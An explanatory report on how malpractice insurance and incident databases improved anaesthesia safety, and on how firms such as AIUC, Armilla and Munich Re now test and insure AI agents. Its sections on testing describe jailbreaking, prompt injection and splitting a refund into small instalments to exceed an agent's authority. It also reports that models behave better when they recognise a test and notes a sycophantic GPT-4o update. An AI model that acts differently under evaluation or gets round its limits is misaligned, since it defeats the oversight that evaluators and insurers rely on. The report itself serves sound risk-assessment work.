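Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started the Closed Claims Project in 1984. A closed claim is one that the patient has dropped, the two sides have settled or a court has decided. The insurer's file usually holds the hospital record, statements from the staff, experts' opinions and the amount paid. Serious anaesthetic injuries are so rare that a single hospital sees very few of them, but insurers had collected records of hundreds in one place.

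Trout and colleagues say that malpractice insurers and the ASA began the project together. Cheney, who directed the project, says the ASA began it and paid for all of it, while the insurers provided access to their files. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), from the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, names doctor-owned insurers and the commercial insurer St. Paul as the first to open their files.

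Volunteer anaesthetists went to the insurers' offices and summarised each file on a standard form. Other specialists checked their judgments. The project removed the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers so that nobody could trace an entry back to its file. By 1999 it held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers that together insured about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 anaesthetists.

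Of the first 900 claims, 14 involved young, healthy patients whose hearts suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. The staff responded properly, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. Cheney and colleagues suspected that heart massage alone was not getting enough blood to the brain, because the anaesthetic had relaxed the patients' blood vessels. They recommended giving adrenaline much earlier. Few doctors would see even one such case, so they could hardly have found this pattern from their own experience.

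The larger discovery was that breathing problems caused a large share of the deaths and brain injuries. The most common were inadequate ventilation, a breathing tube placed in the esophagus instead of the windpipe, and difficulty inserting the tube. Oximeters and capnographs give early warning of the first two.

The ASA used these findings when it made the newer monitors compulsory. But the project published its main results between 1988 and 1990, too late to have much influence on the Harvard standards or the first ASA standards. Cheney does not claim that the later rules would have failed without the data, though no other substantial national evidence existed at the time.

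#### Claims and premiums after the standards

Insurers soon began rewarding anaesthetists who followed the standards. In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved discounts of 15 to 20 per cent for those who promised to use oximeters, and capnographs where appropriate. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, describes similar offers in several states and a Louisiana insurer that made oximeters compulsory.

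The Massachusetts insurer, a state-controlled pool, also cut the basic premium from $24,268 before July 1988 to $17,219 two years later. With the discount, a participating anaesthetist then paid about $13,800. The table gives other changes reported in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Cheney, Eichhorn, Turpin and Pierce, 1989).

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
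| Anaesthesia's share of malpractice costs | About 11% nationally in the 1970s | 3.6% at St. Paul in 1989 | Pierce |
| Share of anaesthesia claims that involved death or brain damage | 56% in the 1970s | 31% in the early 1990s | Cheney |
| Claims for oxygen shortage at the Massachusetts pool | 6 to 8 a year from 1975 to mid-1987 | None from January 1988 to March 1989 | Turpin |
| Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists | 1986 level | 66% lower by 1991 | Eichhorn |

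The Massachusetts figures call for some caution. Pierce reports 27 major claims for oxygen shortage in the 18 months before the end of 1986, or 18 a year, more than double Turpin's average for the same insurer. The claims also stopped within months of the 1987 agreement, although patients often take longer than that to sue. In both accounts the number fell to zero in 1988, but the discount alone can hardly explain such a quick change.

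Part of the fall in premiums had nothing to do with anaesthesia. APSF's *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* reports that the 33 per cent cut at Harvard in 1989 included a reduction for every specialty. Colorado's main malpractice insurer offered no discount and did not require doctors to follow its guidelines, yet its anaesthesia claims also declined. Discounts may have sped up adoption of the monitors in some states, but anaesthetists evidently had other reasons to adopt them.

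#### How much the insurers contributed

In Cheney's data on claims for death and brain damage, the share due to poor ventilation fell after the new monitors arrived, and the share due to breathing tubes misplaced in the esophagus fell to a lesser extent. The share due to difficulty inserting the tube, which monitors would not be expected to prevent, stayed about the same. Better training or safer drugs might have reduced all three, so this is decent evidence that the monitors themselves helped.

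Trials cannot show how many lives pulse oximeters saved. According to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a review of randomised trials found that oximeters reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 per cent but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were far too small to detect such an effect. If 1 patient in 10,000 dies and a monitor halves that risk, a trial needs nearly a million patients to have a good chance of detecting the reduction.

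Even the overall fall in deaths is disputed. APSF (1999) quotes the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, which estimated that deaths fell from 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics to between 1 per 200,000 and 1 per 300,000. Trout and colleagues report a smaller, tenfold fall between the 1970s and the 1990s, to 1 death per 100,000 patients. But Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed death rates published since 1966 and found that they varied widely depending on how researchers defined an anaesthetic death. In the hospitals Lagasse studied directly, the rate had stayed at about 1 in 13,000 for a decade.

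Pierce thought standards and monitors were responsible "to a considerable extent", but also listed better training, better-qualified doctors and more interest in managing risk. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* adds a study of errors from the late 1970s, a 1982 television documentary about anaesthetic disasters, and the arrival of a well-designed oximeter.

Doctors analysed the claims, wrote the standards and persuaded their colleagues to accept them. The insurers' high premiums gave them an urgent reason to start, and the insurers' files helped them decide where to look. Doctors took the initiative again years later, according to PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, when Harvard's chiefs of anaesthesia asked CRICO to reward doctors for training on a simulator. Participants came to pay 35 per cent less for insurance than other anaesthetists.

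The case therefore supports the argument that insurers can improve safety, especially when their customers own them, as Trout expects. But the improvement depended on customers who wanted to fix the problem and had the expertise to do it. AI developers have the expertise, but they compete much more directly than anaesthetists do and would be slower to share what went wrong.

### Why premiums rarely follow a doctor's record

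Malpractice insurers mostly set premiums by specialty and location. Some add a surcharge after several claims, but a careful surgeon usually pays about the same as a careless one in the same town.

Some doctors are more likely than others to incur malpractice claims. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) examined ten years of American payouts and found that about 1 per cent of doctors accounted for 32 per cent of paid claims. Doctors with three paid claims were roughly three times as likely to have another as doctors with only one.

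Most doctors, however, have too few claims for an insurer to tell the careful from the careless. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half the doctors in a specialty are careful, with a 4 per cent chance of a claim each year, and half are careless, with an 8 per cent chance. The average is 6 per cent. Over five years, 82 per cent of the careful doctors will have no claims, but so will 66 per cent of the careless ones. A doctor with a clean record is still 45 per cent likely to be careless, and the best estimate of that doctor's yearly risk is 5.8 per cent. That would justify a discount of only 3 or 4 per cent. A single claim in the five years raises the estimate to 6.5 per cent, which would justify a surcharge of less than 9 per cent.

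The anaesthesia discounts avoided this problem because they rewarded a precaution instead of an anaesthetist's record. An insurer could offer 20 per cent off for using an oximeter without knowing who the good anaesthetists were. The choice of precaution mattered. Many insurers also gave discounts for attending seminars on risk, and Medical Economics' *Malpractice premium discounts* reports that some dropped those discounts as ineffective.

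Most of the anaesthesia insurers seem to have relied on doctors' promises to use the monitors, though one in Alabama also wanted them to document their use. An AI insurer could similarly reward a developer for a particular safeguard, and could test whether it works.

### Sharing reports of what went wrong

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots.

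The FAA responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report. If a pilot files within ten days of unintentionally breaking a rule, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in tens of thousands of reports a year.

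Both the ASRS and the Closed Claims Project gathered events that were too rare for any one organisation to learn from, and both protected the people involved. Most ASRS reports concern near misses, so they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The insurers' files used by the Closed Claims Project record injuries and the amounts paid, which makes them more useful for setting a price, but an injury took five years on average to reach the database (APSF, 2001).

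#### Proposals for AI

Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory US agency, to run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Each entry would describe the system, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, and include records of what the agent did where they exist. Both companies and employees could submit reports. Insurers would build their own shared database, and governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents.

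CSIS similarly proposes combining voluntary reporting with compulsory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It cites an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The voluntary half may be harder to copy than it looks. The FAA can waive penalties for pilots who report because it is the body that imposes them. NIST has no AI penalties to waive, and a company that reports a harmful mistake is more likely to fear a lawsuit. CSIS says the voluntary database needs no legislation, but it also wants companies that report to receive a legal safe harbour. Congress would probably have to create that by preventing plaintiffs from obtaining the reports.

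CSIS also expects the reports to show insurers how often losses happen, which the ASRS model cannot do alone. If companies report 200 false answers by property agents in a year, an insurer still doesn't know whether the agents answered a million questions or a billion, or how many false answers went unreported. The Closed Claims Project had the same gap because it had no count of the anaesthetics its doctors had given. Trout and colleagues separately suggest that model providers could help insurers track how much each customer uses AI, which would partly fill this gap.

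Secrecy should be less of an obstacle than in cyber insurance, because reports of ordinary mistakes, such as an agent inventing a refund policy, give attackers nothing to use. But a detailed report of a successful prompt injection could show someone else how to repeat it, so the database would need to omit those details until developers had fixed the weakness.

Insurers could copy the Closed Claims Project sooner. They would need to let outside researchers read their AI claims files and publish anonymized summaries. Trout and colleagues say that American competition law already lets insurers pool claims data. The main difficulties are that insurers have few AI claims so far and tend to guard their data in a new market. They would also have to work much faster than the malpractice insurers did, because a developer may replace the model behind an agent many times in five years.

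## How AI agents are now tested and insured

The malpractice insurers had thousands of old claims to study, but insurers of AI agents have very few, so they rely more on tests run before the policy begins. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a published standard, an audit, adversarial tests and insurance in one scheme. One voice agent that has earned AIUC's certificate answers callers at any hour for Immobiliare.it, Italy's largest property website, which built it with ElevenLabs' software.

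### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC updates its standard, AIUC-1, quarterly. The company's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reproduces the 15 July release. That release has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data away from other customers |
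| Security | 10 | Detect attempts at prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Stop the agent from straying outside its job, for example into medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outsiders test for false answers every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan what to do if a false answer costs a customer a lot of money |
| Society | 2 | Guard against the use of the agent in cyberattacks |

In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on ElevenLabs' website, Limebear counts 130 detailed controls under these requirements. Half are mandatory and half optional, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do.

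Most of the requirements call for a safeguard but don't specify how well it must work. The one on false answers reads "Implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs." This is like requiring a car to have brakes without setting a stopping distance, to use Trout and colleagues' example.

Six other requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks specific to the customer, false answers, and misuse of the agent's tools. These requirements don't set a minimum score either, so AIUC has to decide elsewhere what score is good enough.

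The two requirements on harm to society have no outside test of their own. To prevent misuse involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a company must "implement or document guardrails", so it could apparently comply by describing protections that its model supplier already provides. That makes little difference for an agent that discusses flats, but it would be a serious weakness if AIUC extended the scheme to frontier models.

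The July release also contains requirements for agents that write code. They should keep passwords out of the code they produce and use safe methods by default. They should also check that any software package they recommend exists, because attackers can publish malicious software under a name that an AI made up. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) describes AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage.

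Human oversight is mostly optional for the certificate. A company can earn it without having a person review risky answers or approve sensitive actions, such as large payments, and without giving people a way to interrupt the agent while it works. Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of an agent, but an insurer covering one with access to a bank account may want to know which of these safeguards the company chose.

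AIUC writes the standard with advice from about 100 security chiefs at large companies, who meet every six weeks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist. The chiefs work for the kind of company that buys AI agents, so they have reason to want strict rules. But ElevenLabs, whose own agents are certified, also helps shape the requirements for voice agents.

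### From application to certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks and has four stages.

1. *Finding the gaps.* The developer signs a contract, and AIUC's staff compare the agent's safeguards, policies and technical documents with the standard. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, according to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited.
2. *Fixing them.* The developer adds the missing safeguards and policies, with help from AIUC's staff.
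3. *Testing the agent.* AIUC attacks the live system, looking for false answers, leaks of data, harmful statements and unsafe use of tools.
4. *Auditing the controls.* An accredited auditor examines the evidence that the controls exist. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says this includes the agent's code, configuration and logs.

AIUC probably makes the final decision on whether to issue the certificate. According to its filing, AIUC issues it after reviewing the auditor's material, and Schellman, its auditor, describes the same arrangement. Limebear writes that the auditor decides, but AIUC and Schellman are better placed to know. AIUC also helps developers fix their agents and tests the result, and this combination of roles invites criticism.

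Immobiliare.it completed certification in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests, because ElevenLabs' software already met up to 75 per cent of the requirements. Sharing software in this way makes certification affordable for smaller firms. However, a weakness in that software could affect every certified agent that uses it, and the policyholders could all have claims at once.

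#### What the testers try

According to ElevenLabs, AIUC bases its attacks on documented failures of real AI systems. Besides prompt injection, the standard lists jailbreaking (talking a model into ignoring its rules), making small changes to a request to see whether the agent still handles it properly, and simulating malicious attempts to use the agent's tools.

AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that these tools limit how much or how often it can pay, and that it keeps a record of each payment. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority, perhaps by asking for a large refund in many small instalments. An auditor who read the settings would see the limit, but might not notice that a customer could get round it this way.

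If the testers find a fault, the report should record how serious it was, how the company fixed it and the result of the retest. AIUC advises regulators to rely on records of what an agent did, such as the tools it used and the payments it made, instead of its written reasoning, because that reasoning may not match how the agent reached its answer.

ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 in each of 14 categories. The number of weaknesses they can uncover depends on how varied they are, because 400 rewordings of one trick would expose far fewer than 400 different tricks.

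#### What counts as a pass

An agent either passes or fails certification. The description of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, says of the attacks that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". But Limebear writes that the tests produce pass rates for each category of risk, which suggests that an agent can fail some tests and still get the certificate.

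A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether one attack in a thousand succeeded or one in twenty. The developer receives a full report with the results, so the customer could ask for a copy. For some products, customers can confirm that the certificate is real by checking a public registry entry, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025).

#### Retesting

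The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the other controls once a year. By comparison, surprise visits to European medical-device makers can be five years apart.

A company that replaced an agent's underlying model the day after a quarterly test could run the new version for almost three months before AIUC tested it. The standard requires the company to name someone who approves such changes and to run its own tests first, but not to get a new outside test. In its filing, AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent whenever its model, instructions or tools change significantly. AIUC's own certificate would be more reliable if AIUC applied the same rule to the agents it certifies.

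### The ElevenLabs policy

According to Kvist, the policy that ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 covers false answers that cause financial loss, data leaks, and advice that the agent had no authority to give. A false answer might cause financial loss if, for example, a caller paid a deposit because a voice agent wrongly said a flat was available. AIUC's customers choose the three to five risks that worry them most, and AIUC designs the policy with established insurers, which carry the risk.

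ElevenLabs did not name those insurers or give a coverage limit. When AIUC launched in 2025, it claimed that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million and were backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The Zeno.FM podcast description mentions Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates insure specialised risks. Some of the money therefore probably comes from Lloyd's, but the description doesn't show which syndicates would pay an ElevenLabs claim.

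It is also unclear how well the policy protects ElevenLabs' customers. ElevenLabs holds the policy, and Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says it covers the actions of agents that those customers deploy. If one of those agents misled a caller, the caller would probably claim against the business that used it. That business might then try to recover the money from ElevenLabs, but its contract could limit what ElevenLabs owes. In that case, the policy might pay only part of the loss, or nothing. A customer would need to read both the contract and the policy to know how far it is protected.

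ElevenLabs says businesses use more than three million of its voice agents. If the policy had a $50 million limit and covered all of them, a defect that affected every agent would leave less than $17 for each. A policy of that size makes sense for isolated mistakes, such as quoting a few callers the wrong price, but it could run out quickly if the software the agents share failed.

The tests have a similar limitation. AIUC warns banks in its filing that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use of the supplier's product is safe, because each customer adds its own instructions, data and connections. The 5,835 tests can't have covered every way that customers set up three million agents. A customer can get its own agent certified, as Immobiliare.it did, and that certificate is better evidence about the agent its callers will reach.

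A certified agent may also have no insurance. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary standard that companies can combine with insurance. When a developer buys the certificate alone, no insurer loses money if the tests missed something.

### Who pays for the tests

Under AIUC-1, the developer signs the certification contract and appears to pay for the tests. This differs from Weil's proposal, in which the insurer would choose and pay the examiner. The insurance may make the certificate more valuable, but insurers are not known to fund the adversarial testing.

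Shopping around for a lenient tester is harder than in most developer-pays schemes, though. A developer can choose among accredited audit firms, and the British standards company BSI now offers the certification too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). But AIUC runs the test attacks itself, so a developer can't change testers without leaving the scheme. This keeps competition between testers from weakening the test, though it also leaves customers depending on AIUC alone to keep it strict.

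Other companies already compete for the same customers. The start-up Klaimee offers a risk evaluation, a certificate and liability insurance for AI agents "all in under 24 hours". In a day, a tester can run thousands of automated attacks on an agent, but there is very little time for anyone to read the code, or for the developer to repair a serious fault and have someone test it again. If customers accept both certificates as equally good, many developers will probably choose the quicker one.

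The Zeno.FM podcast description argues that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game", but this is only partly true of AIUC, because established insurers hold the risk. They would pay for a fault that AIUC missed, while AIUC would suffer mainly if they stopped working with it or customers stopped trusting its certificate. That is still a real incentive, because AIUC's whole business depends on the certificate. But AIUC's position is closer to that of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) after manufacturers started paying for its tests than to that of an insurer funding its own laboratory.

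UL stayed fairly strict partly because fire insurers and building codes required its mark. AIUC's insurers could similarly refuse to cover agents with weaker certificates. According to Gallin (2025), AIUC ties the price and availability of its insurance to audit results, which gives developers a reason to do well in the audit. But this will do less to keep AIUC itself strict unless the insurers also check its work.

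### Other ways to test and insure AI

#### Armilla

Armilla, based in Toronto, assesses an AI system before offering to insure it. It is a managing general agent and a Lloyd's coverholder, so insurers at Lloyd's let it sign policies on their behalf. It launched its AI liability policy with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer in April 2025. According to the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*, the company covers both AI suppliers and the businesses that use their products, for risks including hallucinations and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

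The policy pays legal costs and compensation, but only if the system performs much worse than expected. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that, according to Armilla, the policy would have covered Air Canada's chatbot if its performance had fallen that far. In a hypothetical case, an assessment finds that a chatbot answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. The policy should pay if accuracy falls to 80 per cent and customers sue. But if accuracy stays at 95 per cent and a customer sues over a wrong answer, the business may have to pay the compensation itself.

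This makes the test result part of the agreement. If Armilla overestimated the chatbot's accuracy at 99 per cent, ordinary performance could look like a failure and the insurers might owe money, so they have a good reason not to overstate its accuracy. They have less reason to correct an estimate that is too low, since a low estimate makes a claim harder to win, so the customer should also check the assessment.

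According to AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*, Armilla will not cover AI for medical diagnosis or mental health, and can insure a company for up to $25 million. The test in the earlier example was worth $400,000 to an insurer with a $50 million policy, so it would be worth $200,000 at Armilla's limit. That amount could pay for a substantial assessment, though many customers will buy much less than the maximum coverage.

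In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer also began selling a package called Vanguard AI, which combines a separate AI policy with Chaucer's insurance for cyberattacks and technology errors. According to AgentInsured, the package includes rules agreed in advance for dividing losses between the two policies. Without such rules, the insurers could dispute whether a hacker or the AI agent caused a leak, and the customer might wait years for either to pay.

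#### Munich Re

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance on AI performance since 2018, under the name aiSure. It evaluates a system before covering it. *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, from InsureYourAgent, a site that lists AI insurers, describes the policy as parametric, meaning a measured result triggers payment.

In a hypothetical case, a software company promises a bank that its AI will detect 95 per cent of fraudulent payments, and insures the promise for $100,000 per percentage point of shortfall. If the AI detects only 92 per cent over the year, the insurer pays $300,000, and nobody has to prove negligence or wait for a court. The insurer also learns within a year whether its evaluation was accurate, which gives it a better chance to improve its tests than an insurer that waits for lawsuits.

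The drawback is that both sides must agree in advance on what to measure. They can count missed frauds once the bank has discovered them, but would find it much harder to agree on how often an agent gives harmful advice. Such a policy also compensates the customer for poor performance and may pay nothing to other people the system injures.

#### Testudo and cover for smaller firms

Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's, sells AI insurance and helps its customers find and reduce their main risks, according to Ross (2026). AgentInsured puts its typical customers' annual revenue between $10 million and $500 million. It is less clear whether Testudo tests its customers' systems by attacking them or relies on information the customers provide.

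Small firms are harder to serve because a thorough adversarial test could cost more than their entire premium. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary that began by inspecting and insuring steam boilers in the nineteenth century, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. InsureYourAgent says it sells through other insurers.

A cheaper alternative to testing is for the insurer to send the firm a questionnaire. The insurer asks which AI systems the firm uses, who supervises them and whether it has a written policy on AI, and may refuse a later claim if the answers were false. The answers might identify a firm that has never thought about the risks, but they can't show whether a firm's agent would give a caller someone else's address, which the firm itself may not know.

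#### The designs compared

The table applies the five questions to AIUC-1 combined with a policy, to Armilla and Munich Re, and to an insurer that uses only a questionnaire. Too little is public about Testudo's checks to include it.

| | AIUC-1 with a policy | Armilla | Munich Re's aiSure | Questionnaire only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer chooses the auditor; AIUC does the testing | Armilla does the assessment | Munich Re does the evaluation | Nobody checks; the customer describes itself |
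| Who pays it? | Apparently the developer | Unclear; the premium may include it | Unclear; the premium may include it | No checker to pay |
| Who loses money if it is wrong? | The insurers behind the policy, up to its limit | Insurers at Lloyd's, including Chaucer | Munich Re | The insurer |
| Who writes the standard? | AIUC, with advice from industry | Armilla sets its own criteria | The insurer and customer agree on a performance target | The insurer writes the questions |
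| Who sees the report? | The developer and AIUC; others see the certificate | Armilla; access for others is unclear | Munich Re; access for others is unclear | The insurer sees the answers |

Armilla and Munich Re come closer than AIUC to Weil's idea, because the company that examines the system either carries the risk or signs policies on behalf of the insurers that do. AIUC is more open about what it looks for, because its standard is public. An insurer's private assessment may be just as strict, but that is harder for customers and the public to check.

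Insurance claims would be the best evidence on whether these checks work. If AIUC's tests pick out safer agents, certified agents should cost insurers less than similar uncertified ones. In February 2026, Kvist expected AIUC to lose money at first, as is common in a new insurance market, while it collected the data to price the risks more precisely. Munich Re has been selling its product for much longer, but its results would be weak evidence about lawsuits over voice agents, because its policies pay when a measured score falls short.

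## Whether test results can price AI risk

AIUC and its competitors have to price insurance for AI agents before they have enough claims to check those prices against. Test results can partly make up for the missing claims data, but a premium depends on several factors, and a test measures only one or two of them.

### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer bases a premium on the expected loss, which is the average amount it would pay in claims if the same year could be repeated many times. It adds a margin in case the estimate is too low or claims are unusually high that year. It then adds its profit and its costs, including the broker's commission and any tests it pays for.

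The property firm in the earlier example paid $20,000 a year for its policy. With more invented figures, an insurer could reach that price as follows:

1. The agent will answer 200,000 calls in a year.
2. It gives a false answer in 1 call in 1,000, or 200 calls.
3. One false answer in 500 leads to a claim, so the insurer expects 0.4 claims a year.
4. A claim costs the insurer $25,000 on average after the deductible, so the expected loss is $10,000.
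5. The insurer adds a margin of $4,000. Costs and profit take 30 per cent of the premium, so it charges $14,000 ÷ 0.7, or $20,000.

A performance test helps only with the second step. If testers showed that the agent was wrong half as often, the expected loss would fall to $5,000 and the premium to about $12,900. But the insurer is also guessing how often false answers lead to claims. If the true figure is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 500, the expected loss is $50,000, and the premium is far too low even if the test was accurate.

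The cost of a claim is just as hard to estimate. CSIS says losses from AI systems stating falsehoods have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, in the Air Canada case, to $1.5 billion, but the larger figure is Anthropic's copyright settlement, which was not about false answers. CSIS also lists a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. Even if Google pays only a small part of that, the range is still very wide.

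### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers ask the property agent 5,000 questions, picked at random from the kind it will get in use, and it answers all of them correctly. If p is the chance of a false answer on each call, the chance of 5,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^5,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0006. So the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent gives a false answer no more than about 600 times per million calls.

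A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failures per million calls | False answers that allows in 200,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 | 600 | 120 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 12 |
| 3 million | 1 | 0.2 |

ElevenLabs' agents went through an average of about 417 tests in each category of risk. Even if they had passed every test, and the tests had been a random sample of real calls, the results would rule out only failure rates above roughly 7,000 per million in each category. That limit also assumes that the testers notice every failure, and it would double if they missed half.

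Requiring a clean test still helps screen out bad agents. An agent that gets 1 answer in 100 wrong has almost no chance of passing 5,000 random trials. Tests are much worse at measuring the risk of rare disasters, which can account for a large part of the price. If one call in 10 million led to a $1 million claim, the property firm's expected loss from those calls alone would be $20,000 a year, as much as its whole premium. Testers would need about 30 million clean calls to rule out that failure rate.

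#### Why attacks do not give a failure rate

The arithmetic above works only for a random sample of real use, but adversarial testers choose the questions most likely to cause trouble. If 1 attack in 100 succeeds, an insurer can't tell how many claims to expect unless it also knows how many callers will attack the agent. Real attackers are also persistent. A trick that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once if someone tries it 1,000 times, and the person who finds it can tell others.

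Adversarial tests are therefore more useful for estimating how bad a loss could get, as Trout and colleagues suggest. But an insurer can price risk more confidently from a hard limit on what an agent can do than from a model's record of refusing bad requests. An agent with no access to customer records can't leak them, and a cap on each payment limits the damage from that payment even if someone tricks the agent.

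### Results that go out of date

An insurer usually fixes its price for a year, but the AI agent it covers may change several times before the year ends. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic. Results from a test run the month before would have applied to a different model. Companies also give agents longer tasks as the agents improve. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so it could grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

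Even an unchanged agent can become riskier, because attackers get better tools. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An agent that withstood attacks in March might not withstand an attacker using such a model.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with real users. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose an agent misleads 1 real caller in 1,000 but only 1 tester in 10,000. An insurer relying on the tests would underestimate the rate tenfold, and running more of them would not correct the error.

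Checking a random sample of real conversations would avoid this problem, much as measuring exhaust on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. For a voice agent that quotes rents, the problem is probably small, because a test call can sound just like a real one. It is much more serious for a frontier model whose most dangerous abilities nobody wants to see in real use.

### Test scores in place of claims data

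Trout and colleagues recognize that test scores, which they call "quasi-actuarial data", are a substitute for claims data, but they argue that the scores have some advantages for AI. An average of past claims would hide differences between agents that use the same model with different instructions and safeguards. In an experiment they cite, researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and got very different results, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards. Scores also describe the current system, while a claim that an insurer settles this year may concern a model that is no longer in use.

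Their pricing formula multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI, then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and correlated losses. They want insurers to measure use directly, for example by counting an agent's requests to the underlying model, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how much it uses AI. AIUC estimates that use of frontier AI grew by about 350 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, while incidents grew by about 100 per cent, though the report notes that the data are noisy. If a policyholder followed that pattern, its incidents would double in a year while a premium based on its revenue might hardly change.

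Property insurers already turn inspection scores into prices. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which supplies American insurers with data and standard policy wording, scores communities' fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5. Property owners in places with better scores pay less for insurance. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents.

Fire insurers, however, could compare those scores with decades of fires. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI test scores with later claims. An insurer may be fairly sure that an agent with a better score is safer without knowing whether to discount the premium by 5 or 50 per cent. So for now, test scores are probably more useful for deciding whom to cover than how much to charge. AIUC will be well placed to make the comparison once its insurers have paid enough claims.

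### Pricing from records of what agents did

An insurer could also look at what an agent has already done at work. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose setting premiums from traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort each action by type, such as reading a file, sending a message, moving money or deleting data.
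2. Score the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly someone could trace a loss to it. An action that changes nothing scores zero.
3. Combine the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions, and convert the result into the probability of a claim.
4. Use that probability, the size of the likely loss, and the policy's deductible and limit to calculate the expected payment.

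For example, suppose a trace implies a 1 per cent chance of a $525,000 loss, and the policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. The deductible leaves a claim of $500,000, which the researchers' rules reduce by a fifth because it would be hard to prove that the agent caused the loss. The expected payment is therefore 0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $4,000. The premium adds a margin based on the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses.

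#### Who pays for whom under a flat price

Because they lacked real insurance claims, the researchers simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. They also used records of 1,000 real coding tasks and based the size of the losses on 31 public cases.

In the simulation, charging every user of a product the same price produced prices that differed from the loss on each task by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the flat price, low-risk customers, such as those using agents to process documents, overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while customers using agents for financial operations underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the customers who used agents for financial operations.

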